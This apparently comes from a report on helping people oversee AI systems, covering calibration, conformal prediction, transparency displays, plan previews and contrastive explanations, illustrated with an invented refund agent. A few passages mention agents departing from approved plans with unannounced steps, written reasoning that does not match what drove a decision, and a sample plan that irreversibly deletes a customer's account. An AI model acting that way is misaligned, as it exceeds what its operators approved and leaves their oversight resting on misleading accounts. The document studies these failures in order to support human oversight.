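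Both measures are limited by the agent's own estimates. A car that has not learned what cones mean will give merging and holding speed similar values, so the summary will omit the scene the driver most needs to see. Viewers may not notice such gaps, though Huang and colleagues hope they will. In an earlier study with 72 participants and the video game Pong, a missing critical state did not significantly lower people's trust, whereas a visibly wrong action did. Builders should therefore add scenes that people have chosen, for instance from accident reports.

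The right clips may also depend on the viewer. Some people may work out an agent's goals and reason from those, while others may expect it to repeat what it did in similar situations. In simulations from *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, summaries worked best when they matched how the simulated viewer extrapolated.

### Onboarding with learned rules

Telling operators where a system fails may not change what they do. If they already check every blurred photograph, for example, a rule telling them to do so won't improve accuracy. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) bases training on operators' existing habits. The researchers first record what people decide alone, what the AI decides, and when people rely on it. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people's habits reduce accuracy.

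A language model describes each group and revises the description to account for counterexamples. In one case, it first described a group as motorways at night in various weather. The algorithm then found a similar image outside the group, a busy city street at night, and the model's final description specified an uncongested motorway.

Operators first read a card with the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy. In each lesson, they then decide a case, learn whether they and the AI were right, and see the rule with more examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong. An earlier study by the same group supports stating the rule outright. Participants in that study had to describe the AI's weak areas themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

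The researchers tested the lessons on detecting traffic lights in blurred road images, with 50 people in each condition and 20 images per person:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, plus live recommendations | 79.9% |
| Person with AI, live recommendations only | 81.4% |

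Only the lessons by themselves improved significantly on working with the AI without training (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). A simpler set of lessons, with groups from a different algorithm and no written rules, reached 80.4%. This is close to the 82.6% reached with the learned rules, so the advantage of those rules remains uncertain.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Participants were 74.4% accurate with the lessons, 75.0% without them, and 69.8% with live recommendations alone. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons added little because the AI was 20 points more accurate than unaided people and its written explanations often indicated uncertainty.

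The card in the traffic-light study also shows that a correct statistic can be useless. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. But the operator has to find out whether there is a traffic light, so they cannot know which figure applies. The card's 83% figure for roads with no cars is easier to use because people can often see the road even when they cannot make out the light.

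### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the builder needs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by type | Past cases with known answers | Repetitive work with a few clear weak spots |
| Ability profiles | Results on a broad range of tasks, with demand scores | General-purpose systems that meet new kinds of task |
| Summaries of consequential moments | A simulator and the agent's value estimates | Vehicles, robots and game-playing agents |
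| Learned onboarding rules | Records of people's decisions with and without the system | Work in which operators have formed costly habits |

The refund shop should start with error rates, because it has many settled claims and its first test has already found a weak spot. Learned rules become practical after some weeks, when the builder can see from the logs which errors the operator tends to miss. An agent built on a language model usually has no Q-values, but the builder could collect examples of what it did just before large payments. None of these methods determines whether a particular claim is wrong, which requires a forecast for that claim.

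### How the map goes wrong

**The categories are too coarse.** Suppose that in ten of the 50 two-parcel claims the parcels went to different warehouses, and that six of those ten are wrong. The other 40 contain two errors, a rate of 5%, so the operator spends almost five hours a day on claims below the threshold. A category is too coarse when most checks in it find nothing and the errors share some further feature. Broad labels for abilities have the same problem. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one, so "good at reasoning" is hardly a usable description. However, splitting categories leaves fewer test cases in each one and gives the operator more rules to remember.

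**Conditions change after testing.** Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, note that an AI system's accuracy often changes over its lifetime, and that the system usually needs to be adjusted for each new site. A hospital's radiologists and patients, for instance, may differ from those the developers had in mind.

At the shop, two-parcel claims might double to 100 a day after Christmas while other claims without photographs fall to 750. At the old error rates, wrong payments would rise from 20 to almost 28 even though the agent is no worse at any type of claim. The map is still correct, but the operator needs more time. If the error rate within a category rises instead, the agent is handling something new and the builder has to test again. The shop can tell these two cases apart only if it tracks both the mix of claims and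 the error rate for each type. A growing number of claims that fit no category is another warning.

**An update changes which errors the agent makes.** Even a more accurate version can leave the shop worse off. The old agent makes 20 errors, and the operator catches the eight in two-parcel claims, so 12 wrong payments go out. Suppose a new version makes only 15 errors, with one in the two-parcel claims and 14 scattered elsewhere. If the operator keeps checking only two-parcel claims, 14 wrong payments go out. Cabrera and colleagues cite a second 2019 paper by Bansal's group on the danger that an update may violate what users have learned to expect.

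A builder can measure the problem before release by running both versions on the same claims. Compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version settled 980 claims correctly and the new version gets ten of those wrong, compatibility is 970 out of 980, or 99%. Even at 99%, the new errors matter because the operator has learned not to check claims like those ten. The builder should therefore list the newly wrong claims as well as the percentage, and give the operator revised descriptions on the day of the update. Developers can also penalise new errors of this kind during training. Without these steps, the first sign of the problem may be that checks in the old weak spots stop finding errors while complaints arrive about other claims.

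**Operators fill gaps in the map with intuitions about people.** No map covers everything, so operators extrapolate from what they have seen. But language models often fail at easy problems even when they can solve hard ones, which we wouldn't reasonably expect of a colleague. Zhou and colleagues observed in 2025 that models could solve very difficult university mathematics problems and still get some basic arithmetic wrong. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* gives the example of systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle to play Pokémon. Such examples go out of date quickly, so test results for the current system are more useful to operators than a list of famous failures.

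*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people's beliefs about a model carry over from one question to another. This pattern is predictable, and it means that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people choose to give them.

In an invented example, a right answer earns €1 and a wrong one costs €9, so relying on the model makes money only if it is more than 90% accurate. With a weak model, a cautious user hands over ten simple tasks. The model gets them all right, and the user earns €10. A stronger model impresses the user with some difficult answers, so the user hands over 100 tasks. The model gets 85 right, which earns €85, but the 15 wrong answers cost €135, so the user loses €50.

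The study looked at people in aggregate, and individuals may generalise differently or learn better expectations with experience. At the refund shop, a sign of the problem would be errors concentrated in the claims the operator skipped because they looked easy. The builder can check for this early by having the operator mark the claims they would trust the agent to handle, then reviewing a sample of those first.

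## Forecast the system's success and show its next steps

The refund operator knows from tests on past claims to open the 50 two-parcel claims, but not which eight are wrong. Similarly, a driver may know that the car often fails at closed lanes, but not whether it will handle the one ahead. Operators therefore need a live forecast of the system's success on the current case and a live preview of its next steps.

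### Calibrated confidence

The most common forecast is a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that the agent is right on 80% of the claims it settles at 80% confidence. Many models assign a probability to each possible answer, which builders can use as the score. Builders can also ask a language model for a percentage, or run it ten times on the same claim and count how often it reaches the same decision.

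None of these numbers has to match the success rate, so the builder compares them with the outcomes of past claims. In the refund example, the comparison might give this result:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong payments | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 4 | 99.5% |
| 97% | 150 | 6 | 96% |
| 94% | 50 | 10 | 80% |

An operator who trusts the scores will expect a payment at 94% confidence to have a 6% chance of being wrong. That is below the 9% threshold for holding a payment, so the operator holds nothing and all 20 wrong payments go out. But one in five of the payments in this group is actually wrong. If the builder changes the displayed "94%" to "80%", the operator has good reason to examine all 50 and can save the shop €600. Statisticians call this correction recalibration. With more data, the builder can fit a curve that converts every stated score into an actual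 success rate, then test the curve on new claims.

The expected calibration error, a common summary of the mismatch, averages the gap between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 14, or 1.25 percentage points. This average is small even though there is a 14-point gap right beside the operator's threshold. Builders should check calibration near the threshold and not rely on the average.

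A useful score has to be calibrated and also separate successes from failures. If the agent gave every claim 98% confidence and got 20 out of 1,000 wrong, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator couldn't use them to choose which claims to open. The builder can measure this separation with AUROC, as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe.

Even the corrected scores miss half of the errors. Ten wrong payments have a confidence of 97% or more, and an operator who works up from the lowest scores has time for only ten more checks after the first 50. Ten random checks among the confident claims would find a wrong payment about once every ten days. These checks hardly reduce the losses, but they can reveal that the 99% group has become less reliable. The shop might not find out otherwise, because customers rarely report payments they weren't owed.

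### What people do with a confidence score

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether accurate confidence scores help people use advice. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. They had 25 seconds to compare how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it, allowing for conditions such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

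About half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and both figures were accurate.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but they did change which errors participants caught. Participants rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. In every 100 missions, 20 wrong recommendations had the lower confidence label and five had the higher one, so participants caught about 18 of the 25. People without the labels caught about the same share.

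One likely reason is that advice with 60% confidence is still right more often than wrong. Participants could not gain by rejecting all of it, so the label could help only if it led them to check the advice more effectively. They spent longer on these missions but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Pilots have made a related mistake. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw an aid's current confidence in its advice about icing were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many of those who saw the current confidence reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which meant rejecting it even when it was right.

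The refund operator can examine only 60 of 1,000 claims and would use the score to choose them, whereas participants in the vehicle experiment had to judge every mission. The experiment is a reason to expect little from a percentage shown beside a case someone is already examining, but it did not test whether a score helps people choose which cases to examine.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and the builder chooses how often the set should contain the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

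Suppose the refund agent has a tool that looks at photographs and attributes damage to transport, manufacture or wear. The builder wants sets that contain the true cause 90% of the time:

1. Take 99 past photographs with known causes that were not in the training data. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the true cause, so a high score means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.70.
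3. For a new photograph, keep every cause with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 30%.

If the tool gives transport 92%, manufacture 5% and wear 3%, the set contains only transport. If it gives 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains transport and manufacture, so the operator knows which two causes to choose between. A poor tool will often produce sets with all three causes, which are correct but unhelpful.

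The method works because a new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking of old and new scores, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off. By the same reasoning, the highest coverage the shop can guarantee with 99 past cases is 99%, which uses the largest score as the cut-off. The shop would need 999 cases to guarantee 99.9%.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The assumption fails if the new photographs come from a different mix of products, if customers start using a new kind of camera, or if fraudsters learn which pictures work. After such a change, the sets will look the same on the display but may contain the true cause much less than 90% of the time.

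Coverage is also an average over all cases. On a day with 150 photographs, the sets might contain the true cause for 95% of the 120 photographs of clothes but only 70% of the 30 photographs of shoes. Coverage for the whole day would still be 90%. The builder can calculate a separate cut-off for shoes, but this takes another batch of past cases. Even under exchangeability, long-run coverage can be anywhere from about 83% to 95%, depending on which 99 cases happen to be chosen.

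### Warnings that a case is unfamiliar

Suppose the shop starts selling phones, which the agent has never handled. The agent may still settle a phone claim with 99% confidence, because a model's confidence can be badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data. An out-of-distribution warning comes from a separate check for such inputs. In a simple version, software turns each claim into a list of numbers, measures how far it is from the most similar training claims, and warns the operator if the distance exceeds a cut-off.

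The builder might set the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary claims exceed it, which gives about ten warnings on a normal day. If 15 phone claims also trigger a warning and five of those are wrong, the operator finds at least five errors in 25 checks, or 20%, well above the 9% threshold. Without the phone claims, the operator would check ten warnings a day and find an error about once every five days.

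The warning flags unfamiliar claims, which may be sound, and can miss problems in familiar ones. Two-parcel claims, for example, could be common in the training data and still cause trouble. A forged receipt that closely resembles a normal one will also stay below the cut-off. The warning therefore supplements the confidence score and the list of known weak spots but can't replace either.

### Robots that assess their own competence

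Roboticists have developed broader forecasts, because a robot can fail for reasons that no single score covers. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a machine's "self-confidence" into five factors. For a delivery robot, they would be:

- whether the results it expects are good enough for the user
- whether its planning software is good enough for this task
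- whether its model of the streets matches the real ones
- whether it has interpreted the user's request correctly
- how it has done on similar deliveries before

Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed methods for calculating the first two factors and discussed the obstacles to calculating the others. In 2019, DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme with a similar aim, called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. The agency wanted learning systems that could assess their competence at a given task under given conditions and express it in terms people understand.

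To assess expected results, the software simulates the task many times. Suppose the robot has to arrive within 60 seconds, and that 80 of 100 simulated trips take 50 seconds while 20 take 90. The method weights each result by its distance from the limit. In a simplified version, the successes count for 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the failures for 0.2 × 30 = 6. The ratio is 1.3, only slightly better than even, although 80% of the trips arrive on time. This weighting makes sense if a long delay is worse than a short one. But the ratio is not a probability of success, so an operator cannot compare it with a threshold such as 9%.

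*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such forecasts with 155 people online. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid of debris and craters. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and craters ended the task. Participants could switch between manual and automatic driving, or abort. In some tasks, they saw a statement of the robot's confidence on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw statements based on 100 simulated trips, while others saw random ones.

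Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based statements than with no statement. They also aborted more often, so part of the drop in failures probably came from people stopping before they failed. A failure meant losing five bonus points and an abort meant losing three, so aborting was better than letting the robot continue by itself if the chance of failure was above 60%.

Participants' trust in the robot did not rise significantly. The comparison of task outcomes also left out the random statements, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from accurate forecasts rather than from having any warning at all.

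A forecast made before the robot sets off can also go out of date, for example if debris falls across its route. Rerunning all the simulations every second could take too much computing power. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) adds a check that needs less computation and compares each sensor reading with the robot's prediction. The check calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred.

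Suppose the robot's model gives a 70% chance that it will advance a metre, 20% that it will advance half a metre, 8% that it will get stuck and 2% that it will slide sideways. If the robot got stuck, the index would be 0.02, because sliding was the only less likely outcome. That is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the software would run new simulations and send the supervisor an updated forecast. If the robot advanced half a metre, the index would be 0.10 (8% plus 2%), and the software would keep the old forecast.

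The check detected unexpected events in both simulated and real navigation, but Conlon and colleagues tried it with a human supervisor only in a small demonstration. The updated forecast also relies on the robot's model of the world, so it may be too optimistic as well if the model still does not include the debris.

### Showing drivers a car's uncertainty

Drivers have less time to use a forecast than most robot supervisors. In a simulator study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), 59 drivers travelled through snow in an automated car. One group saw a display of up to seven bars that showed how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster than the other group when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

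*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* describes another simulator experiment, in which drivers did other tasks while the car drove itself. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen an uncertainty symbol had more time left before a collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet trusted it more. Trust rose in this study and fell in the other, but takeovers improved in both, so a builder should judge such a display by how well drivers take over.

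In a later simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, drivers also adjusted their behaviour to several displayed levels of uncertainty, and the information helped them calibrate their trust. But drivers have to keep glancing at dashboard displays, so they may miss a change. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) compared designs in two online video studies with 280 and 238 people. Colour conveyed uncertainty best, and a drawing of the car's planned path increased trust. Because participants could not take the wheel, these studies can't show whether the designs make takeovers safer.

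Like summaries of an agent's critical moments, these displays are only as reliable as the system's own estimates. If the car's cameras miss the cones, the display may show full confidence right up to the collision. A driver used to looking away until the bars drop could then be worse off than one who never had the display. The wrong payments at 99% confidence pose the same problem, except that a driver has no time for random checks.

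### A model of what to show

A forecast of trouble still leaves the driver unsure what the car will do. For displays of a system's actions and plans, many researchers use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to information about the system:

| Level | What the display shows | Car at the cones | Refund agent |
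|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and current or proposed action | Merging left | Approve €80 |
| 2 | Reasons | Lane closed ahead | Warehouse has logged both parcels |
| 3 | Expected result and its uncertainty | In the left lane in two seconds, if the gap stays open | Payment goes out at 18:00; one parcel's label is hard to read |

The model is a list of contents, and designers still have to decide how to present them.

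### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

In several tests of the model, people planned missions for uncrewed vehicles with an aid that was sometimes wrong. In one of these, a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, giving people reasons and uncertainty information improved their use of the aid's recommendations without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also compared two displays. The simpler one showed how the aid ranked the importance of fuel, travel time and discoverability. The fuller one added bar graphs of how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had taken into account. Every participant used both:

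| Measure | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In 100 missions with 75 correct recommendations, these rates give about 82.5 correct decisions with the simpler display and 86.5 with the fuller one. Nearly all of the gain comes from accepting good advice. This is disappointing for someone whose job is to catch errors, because the change in rejecting wrong advice was not significant, even though the aid's mistakes were visible in the graph. If the aid had overlooked the rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing.

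The same pattern appeared when *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this task. On average, fuller displays led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the aid more. The displays did not lead people to reject more wrong advice, and they made people more inclined to agree with the aid in general. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people reject wrong advice less often and left them less able to tell right advice from wrong.

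Mercado and colleagues' participants did reject more bad recommendations, possibly because their display gave them specific uncertainties to check, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. No experiment has isolated this explanation, but a builder could easily test it.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the automated aid was. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. They may have stopped reading the details closely once they knew the aid was usually right. An operator who supervises an agent with a 2% error rate has even less reason to read them closely.

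Tatasciore and colleagues tried to solve this problem by letting people ask for the fuller display. Across two experiments, participants chose it on about 41% of missions. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it and 12 opened it every time. Decisions were no more accurate with the choice than with either fixed display.

People asked for the fuller display more often on missions they found difficult, but no more often when an error would cost them more of their bonus. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) had also studied the effect of stakes, and at least one earlier experiment with a similar task found that people check advice more and reject more wrong advice when the stakes are high. Builders therefore can't count on operators to open the details whenever a case is important.

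Practice also affects the results. In the second experiment on choice, the fuller display made no difference in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, people who saw it decided faster and accepted more correct advice than people who saw the simpler one. A builder who tests a display for only a few minutes could therefore reject one that would help experienced operators.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

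van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical fields. Sargent and colleagues combined experiments statistically in a meta-analysis. Both support the view that transparency can improve people's use of automation without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, was more cautious. From a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

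These conclusions are compatible. Transparency can help in some tasks even if the average over ten very different studies is too uncertain to show whether it helps overall. An overall performance score can also rise when operators get clearly better at accepting good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice, as in the vehicle experiments. A builder who wants operators to catch errors should therefore check how often operators rejected bad advice in each study, not only whether accuracy improved.

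Most participants in the experiments by Tatasciore's group were students. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis on ships that avoid collisions automatically, tested displays with 34 navigators. The displays affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. This is some evidence that the displays matter to professionals too, although navigating a ship gives people more time than driving a car does.

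### Plan previews for AI agents

A vehicle's next step fits into an arrow or a line on a map. An AI agent may be about to take a dozen different steps, so its display usually shows a plan in words. Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund both parcels and close this." The refund agent might produce this preview:

1. Find both parcels in the warehouse record.
2. Approve a refund of €140.
3. Delete the customer's account (cannot be undone).
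4. Send a confirmation.

The preview lets an operator see that the agent has misunderstood the message, because the customer almost certainly wanted to close the case. A log would show this only after the account was gone. The preview works because it shows the object and the amount and marks the irreversible step. The operator would probably approve the same plan if it were summarized, accurately, as "Process the customer's request."

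The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report on AI agents, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, recommends a set of oversight tools that operators can choose from according to a task's length and stakes. These include reviewing plans before execution, having agents signal uncertainty, and letting people change a proposed action. The recommendations draw on what developers already do. The evidence from uncrewed vehicles is only a rough guide to whether these tools work, because choosing between two vehicles is much simpler than checking a twelve-step plan.

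A preview is useful only if the agent follows it, and agents sometimes depart from their stated plans. Some departures are sensible, as when the warehouse database is down and the agent has to look for the parcels somewhere else. But the operator who approved the first plan has not approved the new one. The builder can have separate software compare each action with the plan before the action runs. The display could show a harmless change, such as reading a different record, without stopping the agent, but a new payment or deletion should wait for the operator's approval.

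The builder can also measure how closely the agent follows its plans. Suppose the agent announces five steps, carries out four of them and adds two others. It has completed 80% of its plan, but a third of its six actions were unannounced. The second figure is more important for oversight, because an operator can't object in advance to a step the agent didn't announce.

### Legibility and the Minimal Explanation Packet

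The Singapore companion report treats previews as part of legibility, the broader principle that people should be able to understand how an agent makes decisions, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. Roboticists use the word more narrowly, to cover only what a robot is about to do. The report distinguishes legibility from auditability, which means that someone can reconstruct the agent's actions. A complete log of 5,000 database calls may be enough for an auditor but incomprehensible to the refund operator.

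Under this principle, developers build displays that combine a summary of the plan, a record of tool use and signs of whether the agent is following the rules. The organisation that uses the agent decides which actions are serious enough to bring to someone's attention as they happen. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a commitment by a group of Chinese developers to flag critical operations to users in this way.

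As a possible standard for what an explanation should contain, the companion report points to the Minimal Explanation Packet from Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*. The packet has three parts. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Part of the packet | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| The explanation itself | "Approved €140 because both parcels came back" |
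| Evidence and context | The customer's message, the warehouse record and the result of each database search |
| Signs of reliability | A check that the parcel numbers match the order, and whether a second run gives the same decision |

The second and third parts protect the operator from a plausible but inaccurate explanation, since an agent's written reasoning does not always match what drove its decision. If the explanation mentions two parcels but the warehouse record contains one, the operator can see the conflict without knowing anything about the model.

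Chaduvula and colleagues designed the packet to diagnose failures after a run, but some of its reliability checks might also work as live forecasts. They used a language model to check the records of an agent doing 50 airline customer-service tasks for six kinds of fault. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs where it lost track of the state of a booking, compared with 73.5% of the other runs. A live warning of this fault could let the operator step in before the agent changes the wrong flight.

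Other checks would make poor warnings. Mistakes in how the agent used its tools were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because the agent could recover from them. On a second set of tasks, the agent succeeded only twice in 33 attempts, too few to compare with the failures. The language model judged complete runs, but a fault that is obvious at the end might be hard to spot early on, when a warning would be most useful. A builder should therefore rerun the checks on partial records and keep only those that predict failure early enough.

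### Whether there is time to read it

An operator has to notice the display, read it, decide and act in the time available. The driver at the cones has four seconds. If noticing the display takes one second, deciding takes one and a half, and gripping the wheel and braking takes one, the driver has half a second left to read. People read about four words a second, so the message can be at most two words long.

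The refund operator has seven minutes for each check, which is enough time to read a 200-word packet in 50 seconds and still do the check. Reading one for each of the day's 1,000 claims would take almost 14 hours. The operator therefore has time to read packets for the claims that a forecast has picked out, but not for all 1,000.

The fuller display in the vehicle experiments saved participants about a second per decision, probably because the graphs spared them mental arithmetic. But a review of transparency experiments by DST Group, part of Australia's defence department, found that too much information could make operators perform worse. The builder can test a new item by timing practised operators with and without it, at the pace of the real work, and counting the errors they catch. If the item slows them down and they catch no more errors, it belongs in the log rather than on the display.

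## Fit the explanation to the person who receives it

An explanation informs people only by changing what they believe, so its value depends on what they believed before they read it. Suppose the refund agent approves €140 for an order that came back in two parcels, and gives the reason "Courier's record confirms second parcel". A new operator who finds only one parcel in the warehouse record is about to hold the payment, and this line stops them from making that mistake. An operator with a year's experience already knows that the agent uses the courier's record when the warehouse is a day behind, so reading the line wastes their time.

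*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) criticises most proposed systems for giving everyone the same generic explanation, although researchers have recommended modelling the user since at least the 1980s.

### Answer the question the operator is asking

When people ask why something happened, it is often because they expected something else. *Explainable AI* (2017) puts such questions in the general form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. People often leave Q unsaid, but it still determines which answer helps.

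An operator might ask why the agent approved €140 because they expected €70, in which case they need to know that both parcels came back. Another might ask the same question because they expected the agent to request a photograph, and they need to know that the shop requires photographs only above €200. Both answers are true, but neither would answer the other operator's question.

A contrastive explanation of why P happened rather than Q gives only the difference between them, so it can be short. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan explain why a system decided that a bird was not a magpie. The bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet don't explain it, because magpies have them too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that complete explanations are too much work for people, and that giving one for each case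 loses the advantage of a contrastive question. The builder has to work out the difference and show that.

Some philosophers doubt that contrastive explanation needs its own theory. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben's argument that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts well. Even if Ruben is right, a contrastive explanation still gives a busy operator less to read.

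The foil can also be a guess at the person's likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested this by having participants choose exercises for people described in short stories. One-sided explanations gave the benefits of the best exercise, while contrastive ones compared it with the exercise participants were likely to have in mind. The paper reports that contrastive explanations can improve people's own decision-making skills, though results in other tasks have been mixed.

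In conversation, people rarely decide in advance exactly what to explain. The speaker adjusts the explanation when the listener frowns or asks something else. Some linguists and computer scientists therefore describe explanation as co-construction, in which both people build understanding together. The explainer monitors what the listener has understood and gives temporary help just beyond the listener's current level. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could.

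On this view, matching an explanation to a user profile is only a start, because what the operator needs to know can change during the exchange. The refund operator may first ask about the missing parcel and then want to know how often the courier's record is wrong. A seven-minute check leaves time for that conversation, but a driver with four seconds needs to have it beforehand.

### Different goals need different kinds of explanation

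Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that a system is not intelligible in itself, only to someone with a particular goal. They distinguish three groups:

| Person | What they need to understand | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by the system | Which inputs would have changed the result | A photograph of the label would have led to approval |
| Uses the system | What it is meant to do and when it works well | It applies the refund rules, but often fails on two-parcel orders |
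| Builds or changes the system | The internal process | Which database search returned the wrong parcel |

These groups depend on people's goals, so one person can move between them. The refund operator is a user while examining payments, but is closer to an engineer when looking for the common cause of a day's errors. The display should change with the operator's task, not only with their job title.

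*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) adds auditors as a fourth group. It uses "operators" for people such as doctors and bankers who base decisions on a model's output and know a lot about their field but little about the technology. Operators need explanations that fit the situation, lead to an action and take little time. The paper recommends counterfactuals for them, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. It leaves methods that trace a model's internal circuits to developers.

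Zhou and Danks associate counterfactuals mainly with the people affected, but someone supervising a live system can use them too. The list of weak spots helps the refund operator choose which claims to open. Once a claim is open, a counterfactual such as "The agent would have refused without the courier's record" shows the operator the one document worth checking.

### Model reconciliation

Planning researchers have turned the idea of fitting an explanation to its receiver into an algorithm. Planning software searches for the cheapest series of actions that reaches a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the observation that the person may have a different model of the task, so that the software's best plan looks wrong to them. Their method explains the plan by correcting the person's model, but only as far as the plan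 requires. It can be written with these symbols:

- **M^R** is the robot's model of the task, including the map, the goal and what each action requires.
- **M^H** is the operator's model of the same task, as the system estimates it.
- **π** is the robot's plan, which is the cheapest in M^R.
- **C(π, M)** is the cost of that plan in a model M.
- **B(M)** is the cost of the best plan in M.

The plan needs explaining if C(π, M^H) is greater than B(M^H), because the operator then sees a better option. An explanation is a set of corrections, all of which must agree with M^R, that turns M^H into a new model, M′. It is complete if C(π, M′) = B(M′), because the operator then no longer sees a better option.

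In an invented example, a search robot has to reach a room in a damaged building. Its operator is outside with a map from before the damage:

| Corridor | Travel time | Operator's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 seconds | Open | Blocked |
| 2 | 60 seconds | Open | Blocked |
| 3 | 90 seconds | Open | Open |
| 4 | 120 seconds | Open | Blocked |
| 5 | 50 seconds | Behind a wall | Gap in the wall, but rubble at the far end |

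The robot takes corridor 3, which takes 90 seconds in both models. But B(M^H), the best time in the operator's model, is 40 seconds, so the robot appears to be ignoring a much faster route. The maps differ in five facts. If the operator learns only that corridor 1 is blocked, the best time rises to 60 seconds, because corridor 2 still looks faster. If they learn that corridor 2 is blocked as well, it rises to 90 and the robot's plan makes sense. The smallest complete explanation is therefore "Corridors 1 and 2 are blocked." It can leave out corridor 4, which would have been slower anyway.

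The operator can also use these two facts to predict that the robot will come back through corridor 3. The explanation "Corridor 3 is the fastest available route" is equally true but much less useful for predicting the next trip.

However, this explanation stops working if the operator later sees the gap in the wall on a camera, because corridor 5 will then look like a 50-second route and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if none of the remaining differences between the models can undermine it. Here, a monotonic explanation needs a third correction, the rubble at the far end of corridor 5. The longer version is probably better for someone who will supervise the robot all day, while two corrections are enough for someone approving one trip.

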